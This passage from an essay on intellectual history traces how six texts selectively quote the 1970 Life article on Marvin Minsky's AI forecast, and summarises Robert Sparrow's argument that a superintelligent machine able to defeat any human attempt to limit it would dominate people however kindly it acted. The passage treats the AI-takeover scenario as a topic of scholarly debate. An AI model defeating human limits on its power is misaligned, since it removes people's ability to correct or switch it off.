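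Singularity writers have a reason to quote the warning without the forecast, since readers may trust it less if they know the same man was wildly wrong about the date. Critics have a reason to leave out the warning, because the failed forecast is less amusing if he was also worried about what would follow, and a mistaken date does not show that the danger was imaginary. Both omit Minsky and Papert's condition that people should solve the problem of control before relying on such machines. That condition makes humans becoming pets a consequence of bad policy, not simply a prophecy.

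The forecast is awkward for people who cite Minsky as an authority. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to the computer scientist Oren Etzioni in MIT Technology Review, names Turing, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, Good and Minsky among those who pointed to the risk. It says that, to its writers' knowledge, none of them ever called superintelligent AI imminent. Minsky did call it imminent if he really gave Darrach the forecast. The statement can stand because he denied it, but that passage mentions neither Darrach's article nor the denial.

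### Six texts compared

The six texts that quote the article, directly or at second hand, do not divide neatly between writers who fear AI and quote the lines about control and writers who doubt AI and quote the date. Two of the texts are unnamed here because they are minor: a reader's comment under a newsletter sceptical of AI, and a short item in an online column on the history of AI. Quotewise is a website that collects quotations.

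| Text | What it takes from *Life* | Minsky's denial alongside? | Source given | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crevier (1993) | The date | Yes | The article | None in the forecast |
| Muehlhauser (2016) | The date and the rise to genius | Yes | The article | One verb |
| Sparrow (2023) | Control, sufferance and pets | No | The article, with page | A new setting |
| Quotewise | The rise, control, pets and the Pentagon | No | None beneath the quotation | Distant passages joined |
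| Newsletter comment | The date and the rise | No | Only the year | A looser paraphrase |
| History column | The date and pets | No | *Life* and Darrach | Distant passages joined |

The newsletter comment fits the expected pattern. The reader recalls Minsky's "assurance", remarks that he had won the Turing Award and was badly wrong, and concludes that history is repeating itself. The reader replaces "an average human being" with "human level", and the machine's few months of self-education with superhuman intelligence soon afterwards. These changes preserve the meaning, but the reader treats the forecast, which Minsky disowned, as a promise.

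Muehlhauser is an exception, because he worked for a grant-maker that took the dangers of AI seriously, yet he quoted the forecast date and not the lines about control. He needed the date because he was asking whether past hype is a reason to distrust new forecasts. He calls the *Life* article a commonly cited source of early hype, then gives the reasons to doubt it. Even he made a copying error. Darrach has Minsky say that the machine "will begin to educate itself", which Muehlhauser changes to the slightly weaker "will be able to educate itself".

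His study also helps in judging the sceptics' argument, because he found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in one collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. A list of famous failures is therefore a poor sample of what experts believed. Michie's more cautious respondents are much less quotable. Sceptics can still show that leading researchers were too optimistic by citing the predictions that Simon and Newell signed, without quoting *Life*.

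Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, builds a whole argument on the remark about pets. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, is a critic of the people who usually quote such warnings. They hope to make superintelligent machines friendly. Sparrow thinks that friendliness would not be enough, and borrows a definition of freedom from the philosopher Philip Pettit:

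1. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, whether or not it ever does.
2. A superintelligent machine could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
3. People would therefore be under its domination, and so unfree, however kindly it treated them.

Sparrow argues that a friendly machine would differ from a democratic government even if it asked people what they wanted and then did it, because citizens can remove a government but nobody could remove the machine. A machine built so that it could never want to harm people might escape this argument, but he doubts that anyone could build one. He adds that its fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own. He concludes that if the danger is real, researchers should reconsider whether to pursue AI at all.

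Sparrow's argument depends mostly on its second step, which he takes from the writers he is criticising. If people could keep several machines that checked one another, or keep the power to switch them off, they would not depend on any one machine's goodwill.

Sparrow quotes the words accurately and gives the page, but he changes their context. He says Minsky was replying to a question about humanity's future relationship with computers. Darrach prints no such question. In the article, the lines follow the sentence about solving the problem of control first, which Sparrow omits. Sparrow is arguing against people who think that solving the problem would be enough, and with that sentence included, Minsky seems closer to their view than to Sparrow's.

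Even so, Sparrow needs the quotation much less than the newsletter reader does. Sparrow's argument about domination would be just as good if Darrach had invented the remark about pets, but the reader's example depends on Minsky having made the forecast. Those who use the date to prove that Minsky was foolish therefore have a greater duty to mention his denial.

Quotewise changes the meaning most, although it marks its cuts with ellipses. It joins the machine's incalculable powers directly to the loss of control, then adds the warning to the Pentagon, as if Minsky had said it all at once. In *Life*, the machines get control because people hand over the economy and the country's defence, but in the joined version they seem to get it simply by being clever.

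The history column combines the material in a similar way and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog". But it explains that Minsky meant to warn people against letting intelligent computers run vital systems. This explanation is closer to the original context than Sparrow's introduction is.

American Heritage is another exception, this time among the critics: under a title that calls AI a myth, it alters the joke about pets into a failed forecast. What writers quote from *Life* depends more on their subject than on whether they fear AI. Those who write about forecasting quote the predicted date, those who write about power quote the joke, and collectors of quotations include both.

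### Influence and hindsight

Moravec's numbers influenced later writers. Vinge reports that most people at an August 1992 workshop at the Thinking Machines Corporation accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. His lower estimate of the brain's power was Moravec's 100 trillion operations a second. His upper estimate, based on the number of connections between neurons, was about a thousand times as high. If computers double in power every 18 months, they would reach the upper estimate only 15 years after the lower one. Kurzweil also used Moravec's figure in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Without Moravec's calculation, these writers would have needed another one to reach their dates.

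There is no comparable evidence for the *Life* quotations. None of the later arguments depends on them, and the main ideas were available elsewhere under their authors' own names. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, traces his commitment to the subject to a passage in a book of Vinge's stories. People who already held these views found such quotations later. Fredkin's warnings, for example, had been in print since 1979, but the person who posted them on LessWrong had only recently learned of them from Miles Brundage, who also reviewed Bostrom's book in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015).

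Quotations are an incomplete guide to influence, however, because these people also knew one another. Minsky wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book in which his student Drexler made the proposal that Vinge attacked. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that Minsky, Moravec and Good were among those invited to comment on Vinge's idea in 1998. Minsky may well have shaped the later debate through conversations that left no quotations.
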